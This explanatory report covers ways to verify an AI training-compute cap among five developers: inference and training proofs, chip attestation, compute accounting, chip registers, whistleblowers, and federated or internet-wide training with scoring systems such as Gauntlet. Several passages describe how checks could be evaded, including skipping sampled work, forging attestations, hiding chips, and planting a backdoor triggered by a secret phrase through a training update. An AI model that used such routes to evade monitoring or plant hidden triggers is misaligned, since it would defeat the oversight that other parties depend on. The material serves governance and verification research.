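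| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No |

FlashProve's speed figure includes every token the model reads, including the prompt. By default, a proof over 1,024 tokens shows only which token the model would rate most likely to come next. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, according to Solberg, and a provider could cut a response short and still produce a valid proof. Sable's proofs cover both. The overhead figures aren't directly comparable either, because Anthropic measured FlashProve against a fast, widely used serving program and Solberg measured Sable against its own.

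Sable is unsuitable for closed models because it does not hide the weights. Each proof reveals about 600 numbers derived from every block of about 8 million weights, and Solberg estimates that anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the model. Developer B would need a system like FlashProve.

FlashProve also has the stronger mathematical backing. Its developers proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, and one of its two checking programs is itself written in Lean. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*), so someone still has to compare them by hand.

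### Proving what really ran

A more awkward limitation is that both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions can vary and change the result, so there is no single right answer to prove. A provider that wants to prove its responses must therefore serve customers the whole-number version, which isn't quite the same model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same next token highest as the original does only 86% of the time, although its versions of two newer Qwen models score within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

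FlashProve-Next, which Song developed independently of Anthropic, keeps the ordinary model. The provider serves its customers as usual and records the results passed between parts of the computation. It then commits to this record and proves that a random sample of the parts is correct to within normal rounding. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, *k* random checks all miss it with probability

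(1 − σ)ᵏ.

For σ = 0.5 and *k* = 105, this chance is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song sets it this low because a cheating provider could prepare a huge number of versions of the record and submit one that happens to pass. Detecting a smaller fraction of skipped work takes more checks, with 691 needed for σ = 0.1. At the default of 0.5, a provider could skip just under half of the work every time and still pass.

Song argues that common ways to save money, such as switching to a cheaper model, would corrupt nearly all of the computation and so be detected. This argument seems reasonable for a company trying to cut costs, but less so for a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. The system is also at an early stage. A full proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

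Proofs about responses could still help with a cap on training. Anthropic suggests that they could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development, and Razzaq explains that a regulator could use them to confirm that chips were serving customers. Suppose B says that half of its chips only served customers all year. Proving every response would take at least 72 times as much computing as serving the customers did. If B logged every response and then had to prove only a random 0.1% picked by an inspector, it would need about 7% to 9% more computing.

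A valid proof shows that a response was computed correctly, but not which chips computed it. B could serve its customers with fewer chips than it claims and use the rest for training. To detect this, an inspector would need to know how many responses a chip can produce in a day, and B would have a strong incentive to understate that number.

### Statements signed by the chip

Attestation takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, because the chip signs a statement about its software instead of proving each calculation. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how AI companies use attestation to reassure customers who want their prompts kept private.

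1. The company publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program.
2. The program runs in a protected part of the machine, and the hardware signs a certificate that identifies it.
3. A customer's software checks the signature and compares the certificate with the published fingerprint before it sends an encrypted prompt.
4. Public logs keep the certificates, so that an auditor can find out later what was running on a given day.

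For the five developers, the program could count training operations. The other four would have to trust the chip maker's signing keys and built-in software, as Song points out. They would also have to trust the program the chip identifies, since a program with a serious flaw can still have a correct certificate.

A recent test of AI providers suggests that relying on attestation alone is risky. A security researcher put fake secrets in prompts to many providers and watched for anyone trying to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers, then disconnected three of the providers, and Miller reports that one was apparently a company that runs only attested services. Customers had chosen that company's service to prevent such leaks, although the secrets could have escaped somewhere other than its hardware, so the test doesn't show that the hardware failed.

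The hardware also has physical weaknesses. In 2025, several academic groups showed that someone with access to a server could defeat the protections of widely used processors with inexpensive equipment. In some cases they recovered signing keys, which would let an attacker forge attestations. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Nvidia does not claim that attestation on its H100 chips can withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

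This matters more for the training cap than for private prompts. A customer mainly needs protection from a provider's staff and from hackers, few of whom can take a server apart unnoticed. Under the cap, the suspect owns the building, so B could have expert engineers work on a machine for months, and it would have an $833 million deposit to protect. Seals, cameras and surprise visits would make that harder, but the developers would then rely on inspectors as well as chips.

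### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than answering a prompt. At each step, the model processes a batch of examples, works out how each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts the weights. A proof has to cover all of this, and a training run may have a million steps.

The available systems prove fine-tuning, which is extra training of a finished model. They use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the system VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove one training step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, according to Xia and colleagues. One reason is that the intermediate results take up so much memory. Proving a single step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, so the prover has to work through the model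 one layer at a time.

If the same ratio applied to full training, proving a run at the five developers' cap would take 100,000 chips about 317 years.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only small, randomly chosen parts of a training run.

1. Before training, B publishes hashes of the model's design, its starting weights and the training data.
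2. At every step, B's chips hash selected intermediate results. Devices on the network cables, ideally owned by the inspectors, hash the traffic between B's machines. Without this independent record, B could invent consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
3. B keeps copies of recent weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the copies from 100 steps take up 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre.
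4. An inspector picks a step. B repeats it and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that randomly selected calculations match the hashes from the original run.

The proofs would cover the floating-point arithmetic the chips actually performed. They could also cover claims about the whole run, including its total compute, which is what the five developers care about.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. This excludes the cost of making the proofs when an inspector asks for them. They cite an earlier estimate that put the overhead at around 500,000 times the cost of training. Most of the added cost in their estimate comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, so that B can repeat a step exactly. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, fixing the order slowed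 training by 1.6% to 8.2%. For one common way of dividing a model between chips, the existing software for fixing the order would cut communication speed by 64% to 89%, so someone would have to write a replacement.

Nobody has built the system yet. The proposal lists 13 open problems and estimates that a working prototype would take about 36 months, so it would arrive long after the five-developer agreement expires. The design doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or runs spread over several data centres. Leading developers rely heavily on these methods, so the first version would probably cover only part of what they do.

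Random checks are good at catching widespread falsification, but B may need to falsify only one step. It could train a better model in secret and swap in the new weights at a single step of the official run. An inspector who tested 100 random steps of a million-step run would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of testing that step. The developers would therefore also need some check on every step, such as a proof that no step changes the weights by more than a set amount.

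### The computation that B chooses to show

A valid proof covers only the computation that B submits. B could prove that its declared run used 8.4 × 10²⁶ operations while another of its data centres used twice as many to train a different model. B would then have broken its promise even though the proof was valid, so the other developers also need a way to find undeclared runs.

A proof of computation doesn't establish that a model is safe, either. FlashProve can confirm that an answer came from the advertised model whether the answer is dangerous or harmless. It could help indirectly, because an outside evaluator could test a model that B has committed to, and customers could then verify that B was serving them the same one. But the evaluator would still have to judge the model's behaviour. The five developers' cap limits only the size of training runs, so a dangerous model that B trained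 with 8.4 × 10²⁶ operations would comply with it.

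## Finding AI computation that nobody declared

B can prove that a training run took place, but it has no comparable way to prove that it did no others. The other four developers could only become confident of this indirectly, by learning how many large AI chips B has and what B used them for all year. If permitted work kept every chip busy, B had none left for a forbidden run.

This approach is called compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases a plan for agreements between states on it, and most of that plan would also work for five companies. A developer could secretly break the cap by lying about a declared run, using its known chips for undeclared work, or using chips that nobody else knows about. Proofs of computation address only the first of these.

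A careful cheat would choose the method least likely to be discovered. If the others could detect a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30%, *p* in the deposit formula would be at most 30%, and better proofs wouldn't raise it.

### Accounting for the chips' time

One chip performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second completes about 3.15 × 10²² in a year. A developer would therefore need to run about 32,000 chips for all of 2027 to reach the cap.

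The more chips B has, the harder it is to notice that much missing time. A forbidden run would take up 32% of the year's work for 100,000 chips but only 3.2% for a million. An inspector whose estimates were off by 10% would probably notice the run in the smaller fleet and could easily miss it in the larger one.

The estimates are hard to make because no simple measurement shows how many operations a chip has performed. Baker and colleagues report that chips can run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the task and the software. They outline three ways to do the accounting.

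- Count hours. Electricity meters show how long the chips were active. The inspector works out how many hours an efficient developer would have needed for the declared work and compares the two.
- Estimate operations from power use. This requires a good model of how much energy each operation takes. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to avoid storing the results, so the inspector has to limit how much repetition B can claim.
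- Compare patterns. Different kinds of work produce different patterns of power use and data traffic, so the inspector can check whether each hour looks like the work B declared for it.

Counting hours is the simplest method, but it depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. Suppose a chip's theoretical maximum is 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the inspector assumes that B's chips reach 40% of this, but B's engineers get them to 50%, B finishes its declared work in 80% of the hours the inspector allows. With 200,000 chips running for a year, the remaining 20% of the hours is enough for 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations, which is over the cap.

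The inspector could avoid this by assuming very high efficiency. But honest developers with less efficient software would then have hours they couldn't explain, which would raise *f*, the chance of a false alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such developers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, though that might be awkward among five competitors.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the available evidence into six layers. Each could in principle detect every kind of violation without the others.

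| Layer | What it observes | Who or what does the observing | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data each chip uses | The chips, which sign records for inspectors | Some features exist, but attackers can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have examined | Needs research; the strongest version also needs redesigned hardware |
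| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signals | Sensors near the chips, with a secure computer to analyse the readings | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Employees, who report to inspectors | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Inspectors | Could start soon |
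| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Governments' intelligence agencies | Already in use for other treaties |

Security features in the chips would reveal the most, but they share the weaknesses of attestation, and manufacturers can't fix most hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors can avoid relying on the chips' own hardware by using taps and sensors designed separately from the chips, but they then have to infer what a chip is doing from outside, which leaves larger margins of error.

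The layers that rely on people need no new technology. Large AI projects involve many staff. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

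Paying whistleblowers could also help. The US financial regulator pays them 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips. If the five developers' contract paid 10% of an $833 million deposit, an employee who exposed B would receive about $83 million. A reward that large would also attract false accusations, so the contract should pay only after someone has independently confirmed the report.

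It is unclear how well this would work against a small, loyal group that kept its project secret. Such a group also needs fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. National intelligence agencies might still find the project, but the five developers have none of their own. They would have to rely on governments, which might not want to reveal what they know or might favour their own companies.

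### Registering and locating chips

Compute accounting needs a complete list of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres, which may be hard to detect. Chip production is concentrated enough to make this realistic. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023.

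Ansari rates 20 measures for controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. The ratings below are the most relevant to a training cap.

| Rating | Measures |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection; analysis of trade data to find smuggling; rough monitoring of power use |
| Near-term | Chip registers; location checks that use software |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; hardware off-switches; tamper-resistant location checks |
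| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several parties approve it cryptographically |

A reliable counter on every chip would suit the five developers best. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, which is too late for an agreement covering 2027.

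Ansari also argues that such hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, because it may be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) protects its equipment at nuclear sites this way. A government laboratory might be able to alter one chip easily, but altering thousands by hand would be impractical.

Location checks are closer to use. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

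*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. B could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but it couldn't make a distant chip seem close unless it had copied the chip's secret key to a closer machine. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

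Governments want these checks mainly to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require companies to verify where advanced AI chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). In November 2026, the bill was one of three chip security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill.

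Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the chips are, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

A location check shows where a chip is, but not what it computes. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also found that the checks have significant shortcomings as a defence against smuggling, though it expects them to produce useful leads. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends following up those leads with physical inspections.

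Random inspections would be effective for registered chips. Suppose B has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them. If an inspector picks 20 chips at random and asks to see them, the chance that all 20 are in place is 0.68²⁰, or about 1 in 2,200. If B had registered a million chips and moved the same number, an inspector who picked 100 would miss the violation about 4% of the time. The method works only if each chip has an identity that is hard to forge and B has no time to bring the chosen chips back.

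### What a shared register adds

A shared ledger could be useful for the register because the five developers might not trust any single developer or government to keep it. The chip maker would sign an entry for each sale, and the buyer would sign one for each delivery. If the maker recorded 50,000 chips sent to B and B recorded only 45,000, everyone could see that 5,000 were missing. No single party could later remove these entries.

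A transparency log would provide most of this at lower cost, since two developers rarely claim the same chip. CSET recommends a more centralised system, in which a single entity is responsible for knowing where each chip should be and a certified third party runs the servers that check chip locations. That is simpler, provided everyone can agree on the third party.

Neither kind of register can reveal a sale that both the maker and the buyer leave out, or chips that someone bought before the register began.

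Nuclear regulators have tried this kind of record-keeping for uranium and spent fuel. Finland's nuclear regulator STUK, the US think tank the Stimson Center and the University of New South Wales demonstrated a prototype called SLAFKA in March 2020. The Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control* describes it as a permissioned ledger based on STUK's existing accounting database. One facility records shipping a batch of material, and another records receiving it. The Stimson Center's *Launching SLAFKA* explains that facilities can see only material they hold or are about to receive, while the regulator can see everything.

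A batch also has a "Verify" flag. The Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial* shows that only the regulator can set it, when someone physically inspects the material to confirm its location and composition. The ledger reliably records the inspection, but an inspector still has to visit the site.

Other prototypes extended the idea to several parties. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) reports work for the US Department of Energy on matching records of nuclear material in transit. *The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards* (Yu, Putra and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of a permissioned ledger on a fuel-supply scenario involving two countries and their national and international regulators. This scenario is closer to the developers' problem than SLAFKA is, because the parties answer to different authorities.

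These projects are evidence that the software can handle confidential records and matched declarations, but not that it can detect cheating, because no facility in the tests was trying to hide material. Adoption also seems limited. STUK described SLAFKA as "in the piloting phase" when NEI Magazine covered it. In 2022 Vestergaard, who directed the Stimson Center's blockchain programme, wrote that Finland's accounting system used a central database.

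### Searching for chips outside the register

A register started today would have large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A run at the five developers' cap would need only about 3% of that million.

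Epoch used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so governments could probably find more. Satellites can detect most data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because facilities that large need distinctive cooling equipment. One automated classifier found all the data centres above that size in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

This is fairly good news for the five developers. If their chips use as much power as H100s, a hidden site with 32,000 of them would need about 32 megawatts, roughly three times the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. A 10,000-chip site would take more than three years to reach the cap. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that nobody can rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if their owners actively conceal them. The site needed to reach the cap will also shrink as chips improve.

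Electricity records can help narrow the search, but many buildings use a lot of power around the clock. The same paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similarly steady demand. Someone would still have to visit a suspicious site or find a person who knows what is inside.

A shared ledger doesn't help find undeclared computation. The developers could use one to prove that nobody had altered a satellite image since a certain date, but that wouldn't make the image clearer. Informants and intelligence agencies may also have good reasons to keep their evidence off a shared record.

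### Runs that nobody is in charge of

Spreading a training run over many sites can make it harder to detect. Kryś and colleagues also worry that nobody may be able to stop a decentralised run. If one developer trains a model in ten data centres, a court can order that developer to shut the run down. With a fully decentralised run, there might be nobody obvious to order, and the run could continue after some of the computers dropped out. Kryś and colleagues note that people who work on decentralised AI recognise this problem but have no clear solution.

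Deposits don't help here either, because the contributors haven't paid any. The five developers could at least promise not to supply chips, money or staff to any outside run above the cap. Ansari cites Mueller's more pessimistic argument that AI computation is just distributed computing, and that controlling it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general.

But a decentralised run needs at least as much computation as an ordinary one. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers donated computing time for scientific research, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first such pool to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, it would take about 32 years to reach 10²⁷ operations. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different kind of work, so this is only a rough guide to what volunteers could achieve.

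Money is another obstacle. At $30,000 each, 32,000 chips would cost $960 million. The best-known start-ups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million between them by mid-2025. Large purchases, electricity contracts and staff also leave traces, wherever the chips are. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering could still work against even an extremely decentralised network, since it would probably involve many people.

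This reply seems convincing for a cap of 10²⁷ operations in 2027, but it will become less so as computation gets cheaper and developers need less of it to reach a given level of ability. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any improvement that decentralised projects make. If so, the most advanced models would still come from companies that could sign an agreement.

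### The effect on the deposit

These measures can change *p* a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the five developers start with proofs and audits of declared runs. They then add a chip register, sensors and inspections, and finally a whistleblower programme that has a 40% chance of exposing any violation, independently of the other checks.

| Chance of detecting each kind of breach | Declared runs only | With register, sensors and inspections | With whistleblowers too |
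|---|---|---|---|
| False account of a declared run | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| Undeclared work on registered chips | 10% | 60% | 76% |
| A run on unregistered chips | 10% | 30% | 58% |
| Deposit needed | $5 billion | $1.43 billion | $714 million |

(The deposit uses the lowest chance in each column, a gain of $400 million and a 2% chance of a false alarm.)

The whistleblower programme halves the deposit because it works against every kind of breach, including the hardest to detect. The table may overstate the programme's effect, though. If B limits a secret run to a few loyal employees, a report becomes less likely and an inspector's interviews become less useful, so the checks aren't fully independent. More checks may also produce more false alarms. If *f* rose from 2% to 5%, the deposit in the last column would increase to about $755 million.

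B would spend $960 million on unregistered chips to gain $400 million, which makes sense only if it could keep using the chips or resell them. Misusing chips it already owns would cost much less, so the developers might do better to improve their accounting of registered chips before they spend heavily on searching for hidden ones.

B loses its deposit only if the oracle also finds it guilty. If a panel convicted in 90% of the cases where inspectors had detected a breach, *p* in the last column would fall from 58% to 52%, and the deposit would rise to about $797 million. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in stages, first asking for an explanation and later inspecting more intrusively. They also point out that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. The five developers' panel could establish that B had turned an inspector away much more easily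 than it could work out what B's chips had been doing.

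## What participants in shared training can check about each other

So far, the other four developers have had to check on B from outside its data centres. If they trained a model together, each would also submit a model update every round, which the others could examine. Suppose A, B and C want a model that recognises attempts to misuse their chatbots. Each has private conversations that would help train it but can't hand them over. Federated learning lets them share model updates instead.

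### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains, a server sends each participant the current model, each participant trains its copy on its own data for several steps, and the server combines the updates in a weighted average. A real model has billions of weights, but the arithmetic is the same for each, so this example follows one weight that starts the round at 0.50.

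| Participant | Training examples | Weight after local training | Change | Examples × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.90 | +0.40 | 800 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 300 |
| C | 5,000 | 0.48 | −0.02 | −100 |

The last column adds up to 1,000. Dividing by the 10,000 examples gives an average change of 0.10, so the new weight is 0.60.

The server can check that each update has the right format and arrives on time, but it can't count the examples behind it. If A claimed 20,000 examples, its figure in the last column would be 8,000. The average change would then be 8,200/28,000, or 0.29, and the new weight would be 0.79. A could also train on conversations it made up, and the server would have no direct way to tell because it never sees the data.

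### What an update gives away

Updates can also reveal private data. Take a tiny model with two inputs, which predicts

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*.

When this model takes one training step on one example, the constant *b* changes by some amount *k*, and each weight changes by *k* times its input. Suppose A's update changes the weights by 0.06 and 0.10 and the constant by 0.02. Anyone who sees the update can divide the weight changes by 0.02 and find that A's private example was (3, 5).

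An update that covers more examples mixes them together. If A's update also covered the example (1, 4) with a *k* of 0.01, the changes would be 0.07, 0.14 and 0.03, and dividing would give (2.33, 4.67), which matches neither example. Large batches and many training steps therefore make it harder to recover the data, but they don't rule it out, because an attacker may be able to guess an example and test whether it fits the update. Adding random noise to updates protects the data better, but usually makes the model worse.

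### Hiding updates from the server

Secure aggregation lets the server add up the updates without seeing any one of them. Each pair of participants secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One participant adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose A and B agree on 540, A and C on 210, and B and C on 770.

- A sends 800 + 540 + 210 = 1,550.
- B sends 300 − 540 + 770 = 530.
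- C sends −100 − 210 − 770 = −1,080.

The masks cancel, so the total is still 1,000. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large number, so that a masked figure could stand for any update. They also need a way to remove the masks of a participant who drops out during a round.

In a small group, participants can learn about each other's figures even when only the total is shared. If A, B and C take part, A can subtract its own figure from the total and learn that B and C sent 200 between them. If B then shares its own figure with A, A can work out C's.

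Masking updates also hides bad ones. Suppose A sends 4,800 instead of 800, which moves the weight to 1.00. If the server had the individual figures, A's would stand out. With masks, it has only the total, which is surprisingly large but doesn't show who caused it. The server can't simply leave A out either, because then the masks wouldn't cancel.

A participant could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its hidden update was within an agreed size limit. This restricts how much harm the participant can do in one round, but a small update can still push the model in a bad direction.

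### Averages that ignore extreme updates

If the server can see each update, it can use an average less sensitive to extremes. Suppose four of the five developers are honest and want to change a weight by 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and the fifth sends 9.00.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.88 |
| Median (the middle value) | 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean (drop the highest and lowest, then average the rest) | 0.11 |

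If two developers send 9.00 and the honest ones send 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, the trimmed mean fails because it drops only one of the 9.00s, giving 3.07. The median is still 0.12, but three dishonest developers of the five could control it.

A careful attacker would send a less conspicuous value than 9.00. If the fifth developer sent 0.07 in the first example, the median would fall from 0.11 to 0.10, and that developer could do something similar every round without standing out. These rules can also exclude honest participants with unusual data. If only D has conversations in Swahili, its updates to the weights that matter for Swahili may look like outliers, and taking the median will discard them.

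In an open system, one person can also register many accounts. Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, note that methods like the median need an honest majority, and suggest relying on the attacker's self-interest instead. An attacker who is paid only for accepted work has a reason not to submit something so wrong that the system rejects it. They show that, under this assumption, the system has some chance of recovering a usable result even when most participants are dishonest. The assumption seems reasonable for someone who wants to be paid for doing less work. It would not hold for developer B if B gained more from spoiling a rival's model than from the payment.

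### Training with few exchanges

Participants can pre-train a large language model together in much the same way, but the updates are very large. At 32 bits per weight, a full update for a model with 72 billion weights is 288 gigabytes. Sending that over an ordinary internet connection after every training step would take far longer than the step itself.

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the number of exchanges.

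1. Each participant, which may be a whole cluster of chips, starts from the same model θ.
2. It trains its own copy for *H* steps without contacting the others.
3. It calculates its update, Δ = θ − θ′, where θ′ is its copy after those steps.
4. The participants average their updates, use the result to adjust θ, and start again.

Participants communicate once every *H* steps instead of after each one. Their copies of the model drift apart in between, so the average becomes a poorer guide to how the model should change. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* describes this as the trade-off for communicating less often, and the problem gets worse as *H* increases.

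Late updates are a problem too. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) tested a related method that their company is developing by simulating participants with different connection speeds. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 6.76 when every update counted, 6.77 when 86% arrived before the deadline, 8.67 when 61% did, and 9.87 when 22% did. These were small tests, but they suggest that a participant could do real damage to the model just by being slow.

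### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest collaborative training run over the internet up to March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Anyone could join without approval, although the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s (powerful data-centre chips). At least 70 participants contributed in total. Each round used updates from at most 20 of them, and from 16.9 on average.

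Participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges and then compressed their updates. They split each update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest values in each block. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. This shrank a block from 131,072 bits (4,096 × 32) to 896 bits (64 × 14), making it about 146 times smaller. Participants kept a record of what they hadn't sent and added most of it to their next update. In a typical round, they trained for 20 minutes and spent 70 seconds exchanging updates.

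The results compare well with those of K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, two older models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. The other two models in the table came from earlier training runs over the internet that were open only to approved participants.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
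| Training text (tokens) | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 44.8% | 31.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% | 63.3% | 57.0% |

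This is good evidence that strangers can train a competent model together, but not that they can keep up with the leading companies, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. The models also trained on different data, so better text may explain some of Covenant-72B's score. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled.

The run was also far below the five-developer agreement's cap of 10²⁷ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or about 1/2,100 of the cap. Twenty participants with eight chips each, at 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, would take about 200 years to reach the cap.

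Psyche Consilience, a project of the American start-up Nous Research, was still in training in March 2026. The table shows the model from its first run, which did no better on MMLU than guessing among four answers. Prime Intellect, which trained INTELLECT-1, now sells computing power and tools to other AI developers. According to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026), the company raised $130 million in July 2026 and reported more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue. The products listed in the article include reinforcement learning and model deployment, but not training on computers owned by many parties.

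### Scoring the contributions

The Covenant-72B training run used a system called Gauntlet to reject bad work from strangers. In Gauntlet, a validator scores updates in several ways. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues had developed the system on a model with 1.2 billion parameters in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025).

- Improvement. The validator measures the model's prediction error on a small sample of text, applies one participant's update and measures again. The score is the reduction in error.
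- Assigned text. Each participant must train on certain text. If its update doesn't improve the model more on that text than on other text, it may have copied someone else's update.
- Ranking. Scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator has time to test only a few participants each round. It therefore keeps a running rating for each one, similar to a chess rating.
- Quick checks. The validator also checks whether updates are on time and in the right format, and whether each participant's copy of the model is up to date. In the 2025 version, each failure cut part of a participant's score by a quarter.

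The best-rated updates go into the average. Gauntlet also adjusts their sizes, so that no participant can dominate a round by sending a huge update.

Payment in the 2025 version rose with the square of the score. Ten chips working together with a combined score of 10 would receive 100 units, whereas ten participants with one chip and a score of 1 each would receive 10 units in total. This gave people a reason to pool their chips instead of registering many weak accounts.

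Gauntlet can check whether a participant trained on its assigned text because the validator has that text. The same check wouldn't work for A, B and C's private conversations. They could still test each update on a shared set of examples, but only by giving up secure aggregation.

Lidin and colleagues accept that some malicious participants may go undetected. A backdoor would be especially hard to catch. A participant could train the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, and the update might still improve the model on ordinary text and earn a good score. Parts of the system are also less decentralised than they sound. In the 2025 version, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose which updates counted, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service.

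### How Bittensor turns scores into rewards

Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a public ledger that pays for AI work in its own token. Bittensor has many subnets, each for one kind of work. Miners do the work, and validators score them. A subnet's miners together receive 41% of its new tokens, its validators receive another 41%, and its creator receives 18%.

Validators may disagree or cheat, so the ledger combines their scores using the procedure in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*. Suppose validators X and Y each hold 40% of the stake and Z holds 20%. X and Y give miner M a score of 0.8 and miner N a score of 0.2. Z is secretly working with N and gives M a score of 0 and N a score of 1.

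1. For each miner, the ledger finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support. This is 0.8 for M and 0.2 for N.
2. It reduces any higher score to that level, so Z's score for N falls from 1 to 0.2.
3. It weights the scores by stake and adds them up, which gives 0.64 for M and 0.20 for N. N therefore gets 0.20/0.84, or 24%, of the miners' rewards. It would have got 20% if Z had been honest, and 36% without the second step.
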